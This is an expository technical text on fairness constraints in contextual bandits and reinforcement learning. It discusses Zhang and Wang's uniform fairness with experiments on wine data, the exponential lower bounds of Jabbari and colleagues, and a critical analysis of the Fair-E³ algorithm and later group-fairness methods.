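With one feature, the learner only has to find out whether its weight is positive or negative. If the weight is tiny, this takes many rounds, but the lottery adds little regret per round. Total regret is at most of order √T.

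#### The circle

No fair learner succeeds when the options form a circle. Suppose the options are all the points at distance 1 from the centre, and the weights are also a point on this circle, which makes that point the best option. Other options come arbitrarily close to it in quality, so the gap is zero.

Suppose the learner has narrowed down the best point to an arc of one degree. For any line from the centre through the middle half of this arc, the best point has a probability of at least one quarter of being on each side. The learner must therefore give any option and its mirror image across the line equal chances, because whichever is on the same side as the best point is better.

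Take two such lines, half a degree apart. Reflecting an option across one line and then the other moves it one degree around the circle, so 180 repetitions chain the best option to the worst. More data make the arc shorter and the steps smaller, but enough steps still chain the best option to the worst.

A fair learner therefore has to choose uniformly forever and loses an average of 1 per round. Without the fairness rule, a learner could choose a point within the arc and lose at most about 0.00015 per round.

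FairGap is also hard to compute because it draws uniformly from a convex set, and no efficient method is known for doing this exactly for arbitrary convex sets. An approximate version uses a random walk through the set, but its guarantee requires more than 10¹¹·d³ steps per draw.

### When contexts arrive at random

RidgeFair has to work for any sequence of applicants, even one in which two of them are nearly tied every time. Zhang and Wang show that a fair algorithm can have much lower regret when near ties are rare. In their example of a video platform, the viewer's features are the context, and each of the k creators has a separate linear formula for how much that viewer would watch. The formulas all use the same viewer's features, whereas in RidgeFair each applicant has their own features.

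RidgeFair must treat the applicants who actually turn up fairly. Zhang and Wang's rule, which they call *uniform fairness*, is stricter in that it also covers what the algorithm would do for any viewer who might turn up. Without this requirement, an algorithm could treat a creator unfairly when a rare type of viewer turns up, and a check of typical rounds would be unlikely to reveal it.

In return, they make assumptions that RidgeFair doesn't need.

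- The viewers are independent random draws from a fixed population.
- Near ties are rare. For any two creators, the probability that their merits differ by ρ or less, without being equal, is at most Lρ for some constant L. With L = 2, differences of up to 0.01 occur for at most 2 percent of viewers. This is the *margin condition*.
- Each creator is the best choice for some share of viewers, by at least a fixed amount h, and these viewers are varied enough to reveal the creator's formula.

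The last assumption ensures that the platform never stops learning about anyone. It also excludes creators who are second best for every viewer.

The algorithm estimates each formula twice by ordinary least squares. It computes the first estimates after choosing creators at random for a number of rounds proportional to log T, and then keeps them fixed. For each later viewer, it uses these fixed estimates to make a rough selection. It links any two creators whose estimated merits differ by at most h/2, and keeps the top creator and every creator connected to that one through a chain of links. If only one creator remains, the viewer sees that one.

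If several remain, the algorithm compares them again, using estimates based on all the data so far and a smaller tolerance

ε = C·√(log T / t),

where C is a constant. It again keeps those chained to the top one and draws lots among them. This *ε-chaining* is the same as comparing intervals with a half-width of ε/2. If the estimates are all accurate to within ε/2, two creators whose estimates differ by more than ε must be in the right order.

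The rough selection also matters for learning. Once its estimates are accurate to within h/4, it shows each creator to every viewer for whom that creator is best by a margin of h. The amount of data on each formula then grows in proportion to t, and the errors shrink like 1/√t.

### An extra logarithm

This algorithm is fair with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Its regret grows as log² T, compared with log T without the rule. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, log² T is about 191, log T is about 14, and √T is 1,000.

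1. A chain has at most k − 1 links, so the chosen creator is at most kε worse than the best one.
2. The platform loses something only if two creators are within kε of each other without being tied. By the margin condition, the probability of this is proportional to ε.
3. The expected loss in round t is therefore proportional to ε², which is proportional to (log T)/t.
4. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T, so the total is of order log² T.

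A learner that chose the highest estimate would make errors of about 1/√t, so its expected loss in round t would be proportional to 1/t and its total regret would be proportional to log T. The fair learner needs the wider margin √(log T / t) because all its comparisons, for every viewer in every round, must be right with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

Zhang and Wang prove that no fair algorithm can avoid the extra factor. In their example, the context x is uniform between −1 and 1. The first arm has merit x, and the second has a fixed but unknown merit θ between −1/2 and 1/2. The first arm is better exactly when x is above θ, so the task is to locate the boundary θ.

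After t rounds, the learner knows θ to within about 1/√t. If it used its best estimate of the boundary, it would be wrong only for contexts in a strip of about this width. A fair learner may not take even a small risk of favouring the worse arm, so it has to toss a coin throughout a wider strip, called the "Fairness-Induced Confusion Zone", whose width is about √(log T / t). After 10,000 rounds out of a million, the two widths are about 0.01 and 0.037, ignoring constants. Both the probability of landing in the wider strip and the typical loss there are proportional to its width, so their product is again proportional to (log T)/t. The proof works by redrawing the unknown merit from its posterior distribution, as in the lower bound for FairBandits.

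These rates are compatible with the much worse ones above because the hard cases behind the worse rates violate the assumptions. On the circle, every round contains options that are almost as good as the best. RidgeFair's √T regret bound covers sequences with a near tie in every round, where even learners without a fairness rule must incur regret of order √T. In the example that takes k³ rounds, merits never change, so only one arm is ever the best choice.

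The order log² T also hides constants that depend on the number of arms and on how often each is best, and that can be enormous. For the example with the boundary, the formulas in the proof require an initial lottery of more than a quadrillion rounds. Such constants are usually far larger than necessary, but with them the theorem guarantees nothing useful over a realistic period.

### Curved rewards and the case of two arms

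Merit can be nonlinear, as when a creator's videos appeal most to middle-aged viewers. Zhang and Wang also cover merits that are smooth functions of the context. Their algorithm divides the contexts into small cells and keeps an active set of arms for each. After each stage, it fits curves to nearby data and drops the arms in each cell that are no longer chained to the top arm there.

Under the same margin condition, the regret over T rounds is of order T^(d/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and s measures how smooth the functions are. As long as s is at most d, requiring fairness increases the regret by at most logarithmic factors. With s = 2 and a million rounds, T^(d/(2s+d)) is 100 for two features and about 19,000 for ten.

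With two arms, an existing algorithm by Hu, Kallus and Mao already satisfies the fairness rule, although it was designed only for low regret. It chooses between the arms by coin toss until it has shown that one is worse, which determines the complete order because there are only two.

With three arms, an algorithm may have enough data to tell that C is worse than A, but not whether C is worse than B. If it drops C and keeps B in the lottery, it may be favouring the worse of the two. Once it has dropped C in some region, it also collects no further data on C there and may never be able to compare C with B nearby. The fair algorithm uses chaining to avoid this. It also needs to assume that an arm falls behind quickly enough outside the region where it is best.

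Fairness can increase regret even with two arms, since the log² T lower bound for linear merits uses only two. The results for smooth merits ignore logarithmic factors, so they would not show a difference of that size.

### Experiments with simulated and wine data

Zhang and Wang tested both algorithms in simulations with 5,000 rounds. The linear problem had ten arms and ten features, and the smooth one had four arms and two features. They also used a dataset of 6,497 wines to simulate a broker who assigns each wine to an economy, mid-range or premium agent. The chemical measurements are real, but the agents' profits are invented functions of each wine's quality score.

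They counted a round as unfair if, for the context that occurred, some arm was more likely to be chosen than another of equal or higher merit. For the wines, they ignored differences in merit below 0.01. The table shows averages over ten runs with unmanipulated rewards. "Two-stage" is the ordinary version of the linear algorithm, without chaining.

| Algorithm | Regret, simulation | Unfair rounds, simulation | Regret, wine | Unfair rounds, wine |
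|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: fair | 425 | 12 | 1,077 | 168 |
| Linear: UCB | 319 | 352 | 667 | 693 |
| Linear: highest estimate | 625 | 785 | 944 | 1,029 |
| Linear: two-stage | 853 | 1,083 | 915 | 956 |
| Linear: lottery only | 11,413 | 0 | 2,147 | 0 |
| Smooth: fair | 345 | 0.1 | 764 | 135 |
| Smooth: Hu and colleagues, simplified | 413 | 939 | 1,001 | 912 |
| Smooth: lottery only | 2,083 | 0 | 2,154 | 0 |

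In the linear simulation, the fair algorithm had a third more regret than UCB, but UCB had 29 times as many unfair rounds. The fair algorithm began with a lottery that lasted about 170 rounds. At the average loss per lottery round, this accounts for roughly 390 of the algorithm's total regret of 425.

The fair linear algorithm did worse on the wine data, where it had 62 percent more regret than UCB and still made 168 unfair decisions. Its linear model was wrong for these data because the profits are not linear in the wine's features. The data also violate the theory's assumption that every arm is clearly best for some contexts. The mid-range agent's profit is the product of the other two agents' profits, which always add up to 2, so it can never exceed the higher of them.

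Even the 12 unfair rounds in the simulation are more than the theorem allows. An algorithm that is fair with probability 1 − 1/T should have no unfair rounds in at least 4,999 of 5,000 runs. But the constants in the proof would have kept the lottery going throughout the experiments, and Zhang and Wang gave up the formal guarantee by using much smaller values that worked well in practice. Their count also covers only the contexts that occurred, so it does not test whether the algorithm would have been fair to every creator with every possible viewer.

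## When decisions change the future: the rule in reinforcement learning

In the problems so far, a decision changes what the learner knows but not whom it meets next. In hiring, a decision often also affects who applies later. A firm that recruits only from a few familiar colleges may do well for now, but people from elsewhere will stop applying. Jabbari and colleagues describe how a firm could instead try applicants with other backgrounds, which may lower productivity at first but eventually bring a stronger pool of applicants. They extended the fairness rule to such problems and found that it can slow learning far more than in bandit problems.

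### A firm that shapes its own applicant pool

The standard model for decisions with lasting effects is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). In each round the system is in some *state*. The learner takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. For the firm, the state describes its workforce and its current applicants, and the actions are its recruitment choices.

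In lending, the state can be an applicant's record. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) describes an applicant by two numbers, a and b, and estimates the chance of repayment as a/(a + b). A repaid loan adds 1 to a, and a default adds 1 to b. A refusal can also increase b, because the applicant may have to turn to more expensive credit. With a = 6 and b = 4, a refusal that adds 1 to b lowers the chance of repayment from 60 to about 55 percent.

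A *policy* specifies the probability of each action in each state. To compare policies, we need to weigh rewards now against rewards later. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, does this by multiplying a reward t rounds ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten rounds later counts as about 0.35, and a reward of 1 in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10.

The *Q\* value* of an action is the discounted reward of taking it now and acting optimally afterwards:

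Q\*(s, a) = reward now + γ × expected value of V\*(next state),

where V\*(s) is the highest Q\* value available in state s.

Suppose the firm has a narrow pool of applicants. Recruiting from its usual colleges brings a reward of 0.6 and leaves the pool narrow. Recruiting widely brings only 0.5 in that round but makes the pool broad from then on. A broad pool brings 0.7 per round, so with γ = 0.9 it is worth 7.

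| Action with a narrow pool | Reward now | Q\* value |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit from the usual colleges | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6.80 = 6.72 |
| Recruit widely | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × 7.00 = 6.80 |

Recruiting widely is better by 0.08. The difference is small because the Q\* value of the usual colleges is calculated as if the firm will recruit widely in the next round, so the difference is only the loss from waiting one round. A firm that always recruited from the usual colleges would earn 6.00 in total. With a discount factor below 0.5, the usual colleges would be the better choice.

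### Merit as long-term reward

If merit were immediate reward, as in the bandit papers, the usual colleges would have a merit of 0.6 and wide recruitment 0.5. The rule would then forbid the firm to favour wide recruitment, although this is the better choice in the long run. Jabbari and colleagues reject this version because it would forbid any policy that gives up reward now for more reward later. They use Q\* as merit instead, so a learner is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round, it chooses action a in state s with higher probability than action b only if

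Q\*(s, a) > Q\*(s, b).

The rule must hold for any MDP. An action may mean choosing a person, or choosing a policy that affects a whole group, such as which applicants to target. Merit includes a hire's effect on later applicants, even though the person hired may have little control over it.

The definition also assumes that the learner will make good decisions later. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing, Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2025) describes merit under this rule as the long-term reward of following the optimal policy after the action. A learner that still chooses at random may be far from following that policy, but the rule applies to its choices as if it were about to.

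The rule compares only actions available in the same state, so it does not guarantee someone who applies while the pool is narrow the same chance as someone who applies after it has broadened. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether a rule could also compare people across time without losing much reward.

As in bandit problems, there is always an optimal policy that obeys the rule, so, as Wen and colleagues point out, finding a fair optimal policy is trivial once the MDP is known. This kind of fairness is incompatible with maximising utility only for a learner that doesn't yet know the MDP, though Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, write that the earlier work showed the two to be incompatible.

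### Twenty states in a row

A lottery at least gives the learner data on every arm in a bandit problem, but in an MDP it also determines which states the learner visits. The learner may then almost never reach the state it needs data on.

Jabbari and colleagues show this with n states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the learner forward to the next state, and the other sends it back to the start. In the last state, the forward action keeps the learner there. The reward is 0.5 per round in every state but the last, where it is either 0.5 or 1.

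If the last state gives a reward of 1, moving forward is the better action everywhere. If it gives 0.5, both actions are equally good, and a fair learner must always choose between them uniformly at random. The two versions look identical until the learner reaches the last state, so if we run it in both with the same random numbers, it makes the same choices up to that point. It must therefore also choose uniformly at random until then in the version with reward 1, except with probability at most δ.

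Reaching the last of n states from the start requires the coin to come up "forward" n − 1 times in a row. Let E(m) be the expected number of steps needed to get m forward moves in a row.

1. The learner first needs E(m − 1) steps to make m − 1 forward moves in a row.
2. It then tosses the coin once more. With probability one half it moves forward and is done.
3. Otherwise it is back at the start and needs another E(m) steps.

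Therefore E(m) = E(m − 1) + 1 + E(m)/2, which gives E(m) = 2E(m − 1) + 2. Since E(1) = 2, the expected wait for n states is 2ⁿ − 2.

| Number of states | Expected steps with coin tosses | Steps straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 19 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 29 |

With 20 states, a firm that made one such decision a day would need nearly 2,900 years. If there are three actions and two of them lead back to the start, the expected wait rises to about 1.7 billion steps. With k actions and n states, the expected wait is of order kⁿ.

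An optimistic learner avoids this. Like a UCB algorithm, it assumes that whatever it has not seen is as good as possible. If it knows where the actions lead, it expects a reward of 1 in the last state and walks straight there in 19 steps. If it does not know, it needs longer, but not exponentially longer. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites a bound of S·A·T steps for the optimistic algorithm R-MAX when chance plays no part, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an episode. With 20 states, two actions and episodes of 20 steps, the bound is 800 steps.

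Optimism still works when outcomes depend on chance. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* analyses the algorithm UCB-VI, which adds an exploration bonus to every action in every state and plans as if the bonuses were real rewards. With S states and A actions, its regret over T episodes of H steps is of order HS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the regret grows only in proportion to the number of states.

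If the last state gives a reward of 0.5, the optimistic learner breaks the rule, because it has favoured one action over an equally good one for 19 rounds. For a firm, this could mean targeting one population of applicants over another without good reason. If the last state gives a reward of 1, the fair learner gets half a unit less per round than the best policy, or about 524,000 units less over the expected wait. The rule does not allow the firm to accept 19 possibly unfair rounds to avoid this loss.

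By the formal theorem, every fair learner needs at least on the order of kⁿ steps to come close to the optimum when δ is below 1/4 and γ is above 1/2. The theorem measures a learner by the V\* values of the states it visits, that is, by how well it could do from those states. With 20 states and γ = 0.99, the first state is worth 91 out of a possible 100, so a learner that never left it would come close by this measure. The theorem therefore matters only for rows that are long compared with 1/(1 − γ). The expected wait of a million steps does not depend on γ.

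### Two ways to relax the rule

Jabbari and colleagues consider two weaker rules, each with a tolerance α.

- *Approximate-choice fairness* allows the learner to choose a worse action with a probability at most α higher than a better one.
- *Approximate-action fairness* allows the learner to favour a worse action, by any amount, if its Q\* value is at most α lower.

Take the firm with Q\* values of 6.72 for the usual colleges and 6.80 for recruiting widely, and let α = 0.1.

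| Rule | Highest chance the firm may give the usual colleges | Lower bound on learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | 50 percent | order kⁿ |
| Approximate-choice fairness | 55 percent | order (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ |
| Approximate-action fairness | 100 percent | roughly k^(1/(1 − γ)) |

Under approximate-choice fairness, the firm can slightly favour one population of applicants even if the other is much better, but it can never concentrate on one without good evidence. This hardly helps the learner in the row of states. It may now move forward with probability 0.55, which reduces the expected wait for 20 states from about a million steps to 190,000. But each further state still multiplies the wait by about 1.8, so the expected wait for 40 states is about 30 billion steps.

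Approximate-action fairness no longer protects equals, so the firm may recruit from one of two equally good populations and ignore the other forever. Jabbari and colleagues still consider it the most fitting relaxation, because the firm must learn enough about each population to rule out a large difference in quality. They regard this as an improvement on current practice, in which companies know much less about the effects of hiring from under-represented groups.

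Small differences can also add up under this rule. The firm may choose the usual colleges in every round, since they are only 0.08 worse each time. If it does so forever, its total is 6.00 instead of 6.80, a loss of eight times the per-round tolerance. Only a separate requirement of near-optimal reward would prevent this.

#### Why discounting helps

Under approximate-action fairness, a learner must choose two actions with equal probability only if each might be more than α better than the other. Discounting limits how often this can happen, because distant rewards contribute little to Q\* values.

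In a row of 1,000 states whose last state gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, going back to the start delays the higher reward. For a learner more than 37 steps from the end, this delay lowers the discounted reward by less than 0.1, so the learner is free to move forward every time. The rule can require coin tosses only in the last stretch, whose length depends on γ and α and not on the number of states. Under exact fairness, the learner would have to toss a coin in each of the 999 states before the last.

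Jabbari and colleagues prove that approximate-action fairness can still require exponential time in 1/(1 − γ). Their example is a row of about ln(1/(2α))/(1 − γ) states, or about 16 for these values. If the last state gives a reward of 1, moving forward is worth roughly α or more in every state. They conclude that the learner must choose actions uniformly at random until it reaches the last state. Their bound is of order k^(c/(1 − γ)), where c is a constant that can be close to 1.

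The row alone does not quite justify this conclusion. Moving forward is never worse than going back, whether the reward in the last state is 0.5 or 1. A learner that always moved forward would therefore obey approximate-action fairness in both versions.

We can fix the argument by placing a possible higher reward at the end of each direction. Suppose that choosing either action 15 times in a row leads to a final state, with a different final state for each action. Switching actions resets the count. One of the final states gives a reward of 1, and every other state gives 0.5. Until the learner has seen a final state, either action might be better by at least 0.5 × 0.9¹⁵, or 0.103. This is more than α, so the learner must choose between the actions with equal probability, and it takes an expected 2¹⁵ − 1, or 32,767, rounds to reach a final state. If the final states were much further away,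 the difference at the start would fall below 0.1, and the learner could pick a direction.

How much discounting helps depends on γ. With two actions, 2^(1/(1 − γ)) is 1,024 for γ = 0.9 and about a million for γ = 0.95, but for γ = 0.99 it has 31 digits. Jabbari and colleagues note that researchers generally treat γ as a constant, so that 1/(1 − γ) is much smaller than the number of states. However, γ applies to each round, so it depends on how often the firm decides. For a firm that discounts the future by 10 percent a year, 1/(1 − γ) is 10 if it decides once a year. If it decides every day, 1/(1 − γ) is about 3,500, and the bound has more than a thousand digits.

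### Is the row of states a realistic example?

The row is a well-known hard case for random exploration in general. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) shows that a learner exploring at random needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to cross it, and attributes the difficulty to "trapdoors" that return the learner to the start. The video game Montezuma's Revenge, which is notoriously hard for many learning systems, has this structure because the player's character goes back to the start after dying.

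A firm would face the same problem if a new recruitment programme produced results only after 19 uninterrupted rounds and a single break erased all progress. Most working relationships with a college would probably survive a break, at least in part. The following table shows how much this matters in a row of 20 states, for a learner that is given where each action leads and is fair in the exact sense.

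| How the row works | Expected steps to the last state |
|---|---|
| A step back leads to the start | 1,048,574 |
| A step back leads to the previous state | 380 |
| A step back leads to a state picked at random | 20 |
| A step back leads to the start, but each state pays slightly more than the one before | 209 |

In the second case, the learner can undo a step without losing all its progress. Liu and Brunskill prove more generally that if every move between two states is as likely as the reverse move, random exploration leaves no state exponentially rare. Many navigation problems have this property. Liu and Brunskill also explain why restarts do less harm in games such as Pong, where a restart can put the learner in many different situations.

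The last case is fast because the learner has to choose at random only at the edge of what it has already seen. Once it has seen that the second state gives a higher reward than the first, it knows that moving forward from the first state is better, and the rule lets it move forward every time. A firm is in this position if a recruitment programme brings visible results at every stage.

The lending model of Jabbari and Wang has a similar structure. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score, which makes the next repayment more likely, and a default lowers the score by a fixed amount instead of resetting it. Under further assumptions, they prove that a policy of investing in borrowers whose scores should rise loses little or nothing in the long run compared with the best policy. But their notion of fairness limits the difference between the average scores of two groups, and their lender knows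 the repayment probabilities from the start. The result shows that fairness need not reduce long-run returns much when decisions have long-term effects, but not that a fair learner could find the right policy quickly.

Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 simulated environments, most of them video games, in which chance plays no part. In 104 of them, the actions that have the highest value if the player acts randomly afterwards are also optimal. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved 80 of these 104 environments within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends this work to environments where chance matters.

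This is encouraging for a fair learner, which has to begin with random play anyway. In the row of states, moving forward also has the higher value for a random player if the last state gives a reward of 1, but the difference is far too small to detect because such a player spends only one round in 524,288 in that state. Video game scores also don't show whether the learner had enough evidence to favour one action over another.

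Some theorems avoid the problem by assumption. Wen and colleagues study learning under statistical parity and assume that their cautious initial policy takes every action in every state in at least a fraction λ of rounds. The exploration they require grows in proportion to 1/λ². If the initial policy chooses actions by coin toss in the row of 20 states, λ is about one in a million, so 1/λ² is about a trillion.

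The difficulty disappears if the learner can work out what would have happened after the actions it did not take. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study systems in which the only unknown is an outside influence that the learner's actions cannot change. For example, a shop that observes the day's demand can calculate what it would have earned with any other stock order. They prove that such a learner needs no deliberate exploration, and that its regret over K episodes grows only like √K. They do not consider fairness, but a fair learner would benefit in the same way, since its coin tosses would no longer limit what it can observe.

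The result requires the learner to know how its actions affect the state and what reward each action would bring. Liang and colleagues show that without this knowledge, a learner that never explores can lose a constant amount per round forever. Lenders and employers usually lack this knowledge because they don't find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

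## Learning fairly in a system with states: Fair-E³ and later algorithms

Approximate-action fairness lets a learner favour a worse action if its Q\* value is at most α lower. Jabbari and colleagues designed the Fair-E³ algorithm for this rule. For a fixed discount factor, its running time grows polynomially with the number of states instead of exponentially, but it still needs far too many rounds for any lender or employer to run it as written. Later researchers mostly changed the rule, and some obtained much better bounds.

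### Why E³ and not an optimistic algorithm

E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, was the first algorithm proven to learn to act almost optimally in polynomial time. A state counts as *known* once the algorithm has tried every action there often enough. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least there. In a known state, it plans either to collect reward among the known states or to reach an unknown one.

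Later algorithms such as R-MAX learn faster through optimism, which can mean choosing a little-known action with certainty. Jabbari and colleagues write that fairness generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty" instead. E³ also breaks this rule, because it gives the least-tried action probability 1. But it separates exploration from exploitation, so Jabbari and colleagues could make each one fair on its own.

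### One run of Fair-E³

The algorithm takes the tolerance α, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. It also uses T\*, roughly the number of rounds after which the optimal policy's results no longer depend on its starting state. A learner that doesn't know T\* can run the algorithm for T\* = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

1. In an unknown state, choose every action with equal probability for the next H rounds, whatever states come up. Record the result as one random trajectory from the starting state.
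2. Call a state known once enough trajectories have started there.
3. In a known state, build an *exploitation model*. It keeps the estimated rewards and transitions of the known states and merges all unknown states into one, which pays nothing and has no exit.
4. Build an *exploration model* with the same transitions. It pays 1 in the merged state and 0 everywhere else.
5. In both models, remove every action whose estimated Q\* value is more than α below the best in its state. The result is a *restricted MDP*.
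6. Find the best policy in the restricted exploration model, and simulate it to estimate the probability that it reaches an unknown state within 2T\* rounds.
7. If this probability is large enough, at least on the order of ε/T\*, follow that policy. Otherwise, follow the best policy in the restricted exploitation model for T\* rounds.
8. On reaching an unknown state, stop and go back to step 1.

Suppose the firm with a narrow pool of applicants knows that pool but not yet the broad one. In the exploitation model, recruiting from the usual colleges forever is worth 6.0. Recruiting widely is worth only 0.5, because it leads to the merged state, where the reward is zero. In the exploration model, recruiting widely earns the reward at once. The true Q\* values are 6.72 and 6.80, so with α = 0.1 step 5 should keep both actions. In the simulation, recruiting widely always leads to an unknown state,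 so the firm explores.

Jabbari and colleagues prove that at least one of the two plans is always good. Suppose the optimal policy earns β more over T rounds than the best policy that stays among the known states. The difference must come from runs that pass through unknown states. A run of T rounds can earn at most T, so the optimal policy must reach an unknown state with probability at least β/T. A policy that tries to escape the known states will therefore succeed reasonably often.

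This argument still holds after actions are removed, because the optimal policy uses only the best action in each state, and that action is kept. If no actions were removed, the exploration plan could be unfair, because it might choose a very poor action with certainty just because that action leads quickly to an unknown state.

The theorem also assumes that the share of time a policy spends in each state, over the long run, doesn't depend on the starting state. The firm violates this assumption because, if it always uses the usual colleges, the pool stays as narrow or broad as it was at the start. The assumption would hold if the pool had a small chance of changing by itself in each round.

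### When a state counts as known

E³ needs to know only the immediate reward of each action and where it leads. Fair-E³ also needs the Q\* value of each action before it may favour one, even if most of the states ahead are still unknown. It therefore calls a state known only after k times the larger of these two numbers of trajectories, ignoring constants:

- m₁ = k^(H+3) · n · (1/((1 − γ)α))² · ln(k/δ), for the Q\* values;
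- m₂ = (n/min{ε, α})⁴ · H⁸ · ln(1/δ), for the rewards and transitions.

Here n is the number of states and k is the number of actions. A trajectory lasts H = ln(ε(1 − γ))/ln γ rounds, after which the remaining rewards are together worth at most ε.

The factor k^H arises because the learner has to judge the optimal policy by watching random play. With two actions, a random trajectory of 44 rounds has a 1 in 2⁴⁴ chance, or about one in 18 trillion, of matching a given policy in every round. Because the learner can reuse the same trajectories to judge every policy, the number of policies that assign one action to each state, kⁿ, enters the bound only through its logarithm, which gives the factor n.

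Fair-E³ uses a single cut-off instead of comparing overlapping intervals. This is enough because the number of trajectories fixes the accuracy in advance, so all the estimates in a known state have the same margin of error. It also doesn't need chains, because the rule allows unequal chances for actions of nearly equal value. The drawback is that the number of trajectories does not depend on the data. FairBandits ends its lottery as soon as the intervals separate, but Fair-E³ collects the same number of trajectories whether an action is worse by 5 or by 0.11.

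### Does the result satisfy the definition?

By the formal definition, if Q\*(s, a) exceeds Q\*(s, b) by more than α, then a must be at least as likely to be chosen in state s as b. The random trajectories satisfy this because every action is equally likely. Every policy in a restricted MDP built from the true Q\* values also satisfies it, because removed actions are never chosen and the remaining ones are all within α of the best, so no action is more than α better than any of them.

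However, the learner has only estimates, and Jabbari and colleagues allow each an error of up to α/2. Actions up to 2α worse than the best can therefore remain, although they conclude that only actions within α do. Suppose that α = 0.1 and that two actions have Q\* values of 6.80 and 6.61. Their estimates may be 6.75 and 6.66, which differ by 0.09, less than α, so both actions remain. The learner may then choose the second one every time, although it is worse by 0.19.

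Running the algorithm with α/2 in place of α fixes this. It requires four times as many trajectories for the Q\* values and up to 16 times as many for the transitions, so the order of the bound does not change.

Another weak point in the proof is that the lemma Jabbari and colleagues cite for the accuracy of the estimates covers only the models in which the unknown states are merged. The definition of fairness refers to Q\* values in the real system, which can be very different from those in the merged models. In the firm's exploitation model, recruiting widely is worth 0.5 and using the usual colleges 6.0, so a cut based on these figures would remove wide recruitment. If a broad pool gave a reward of 0.9 per round instead of 0.7, wide recruitment would be better by 0.26 in the real system, and favouring the usual colleges would break the fairness rule. The cut must therefore use the estimates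 from the random trajectories, which come from the real system. Jabbari and colleagues define the restricted MDP in this way, so the algorithm is sound on this point even though the cited lemma is not enough.

### The running time in numbers

According to the theorem, Fair-E³ comes close to the optimum after a number of steps of the order

n⁵ · T\* · k^(1/(1 − γ) + 5) / (min{α⁴, ε⁴} · ε² · (1 − γ)¹²),

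ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent of k is 1/(1 − γ) + 5 here, while the test for known states has H + 3. The difference is large, as the following table shows for two actions and ε = 0.1.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon H | 2^(H+3), from the test for known states | 2^(1/(1 − γ)), from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 256 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 1,024 |
| 0.95 | 104 | 1.6 × 10³² | about a million |
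| 0.99 | 688 | about 10²⁰⁸ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With γ = 0.9, a firm that makes a thousand decisions a day would need about 17 billion years to collect 1.4 × 10¹⁴ trajectories from a single state. The other factors lengthen this time much further. With 20 states, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m₁ is about 10²⁰ and the polynomial requirement m₂ is about 7 × 10²².

The appendix does not explain how H in the exponent becomes 1/(1 − γ). The horizon H is roughly 1/(1 − γ) times ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))), and this logarithm is 4.6 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. It cannot be dropped even from a bound that ignores logarithmic factors, because it multiplies the exponent rather than the whole bound.

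The discrepancy does not show at γ = 0.9, because the theorem's bound contains high powers of 1/(1 − γ), but it does at γ = 0.95. If all 20 states have to become known, the random trajectories alone then take about 2 × 10⁴² steps, while the theorem guarantees success after about 4 × 10³⁵ times T\*. Shorter trajectories would not solve the problem, because they would make the estimates too inaccurate. With γ = 0.9, rewards after the first ten rounds can still account for 35 percent of the total value, so estimates from ten-round trajectories could not be accurate to within 0.1.

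The theorem's main conclusion holds, because the running time is still polynomial in the number of states for fixed γ, ε and k. But the upper bound no longer matches the lower bound, which is of order k^(c/(1 − γ)) with c below 1, although Jabbari and colleagues say it does.

The guarantee is also modest. It allows the average value of the visited states to be 2ε/(1 − γ) below that of the optimal policy. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. The theorem's polynomial bound can also be larger than an exponential one for small systems. If T\* equals the number of states n, the bound for these values is below 2ⁿ only when n is at least 116.

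### Rules that compare groups

Without a fairness rule, a learner can come close to the optimum in time polynomial in every parameter, including 1/(1 − γ). Jabbari and colleagues ended by asking whether there is a meaningful fairness rule that also allows this.

Jabbari and Wang say that later work moved from merit to limits on average reward or return across the population. In Fair-E³, the actions stand for the people or populations that the rule protects, whereas in much of the later work the states describe the people, and an action is something the learner does to them, such as granting a loan.

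Five later works prove related results. Wen and colleagues limit the difference in average outcomes between two groups, as does *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023). *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applies such a limit to every step of an episode. *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2024) guarantees that each arm is selected some minimum share of the time. Eaton and colleagues, including Kearns and Roth from the original team, maximise the reward of the worst-off group.

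| Work | How it deals with uncertainty | Bound | When the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A trial phase of fixed length, with the same chance for everyone | Regret of order N^(2/3) after N episodes | In every episode |
| Satija and colleagues | Caution about fairness, optimism about reward | Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes | In every episode |
| Deng and colleagues | A looser fairness limit while data are scarce | Loss and violation in episode k of order k^(−1/3) | In the limit |
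| Wang and colleagues | The most favourable model that fits the data | Regret and violation of order √T | In the limit, or in every episode in a variant |
| Eaton and colleagues | Left to an ordinary learning algorithm | Polynomial when the states can be listed | Only for the final result |

#### A trial phase that is fair in any system

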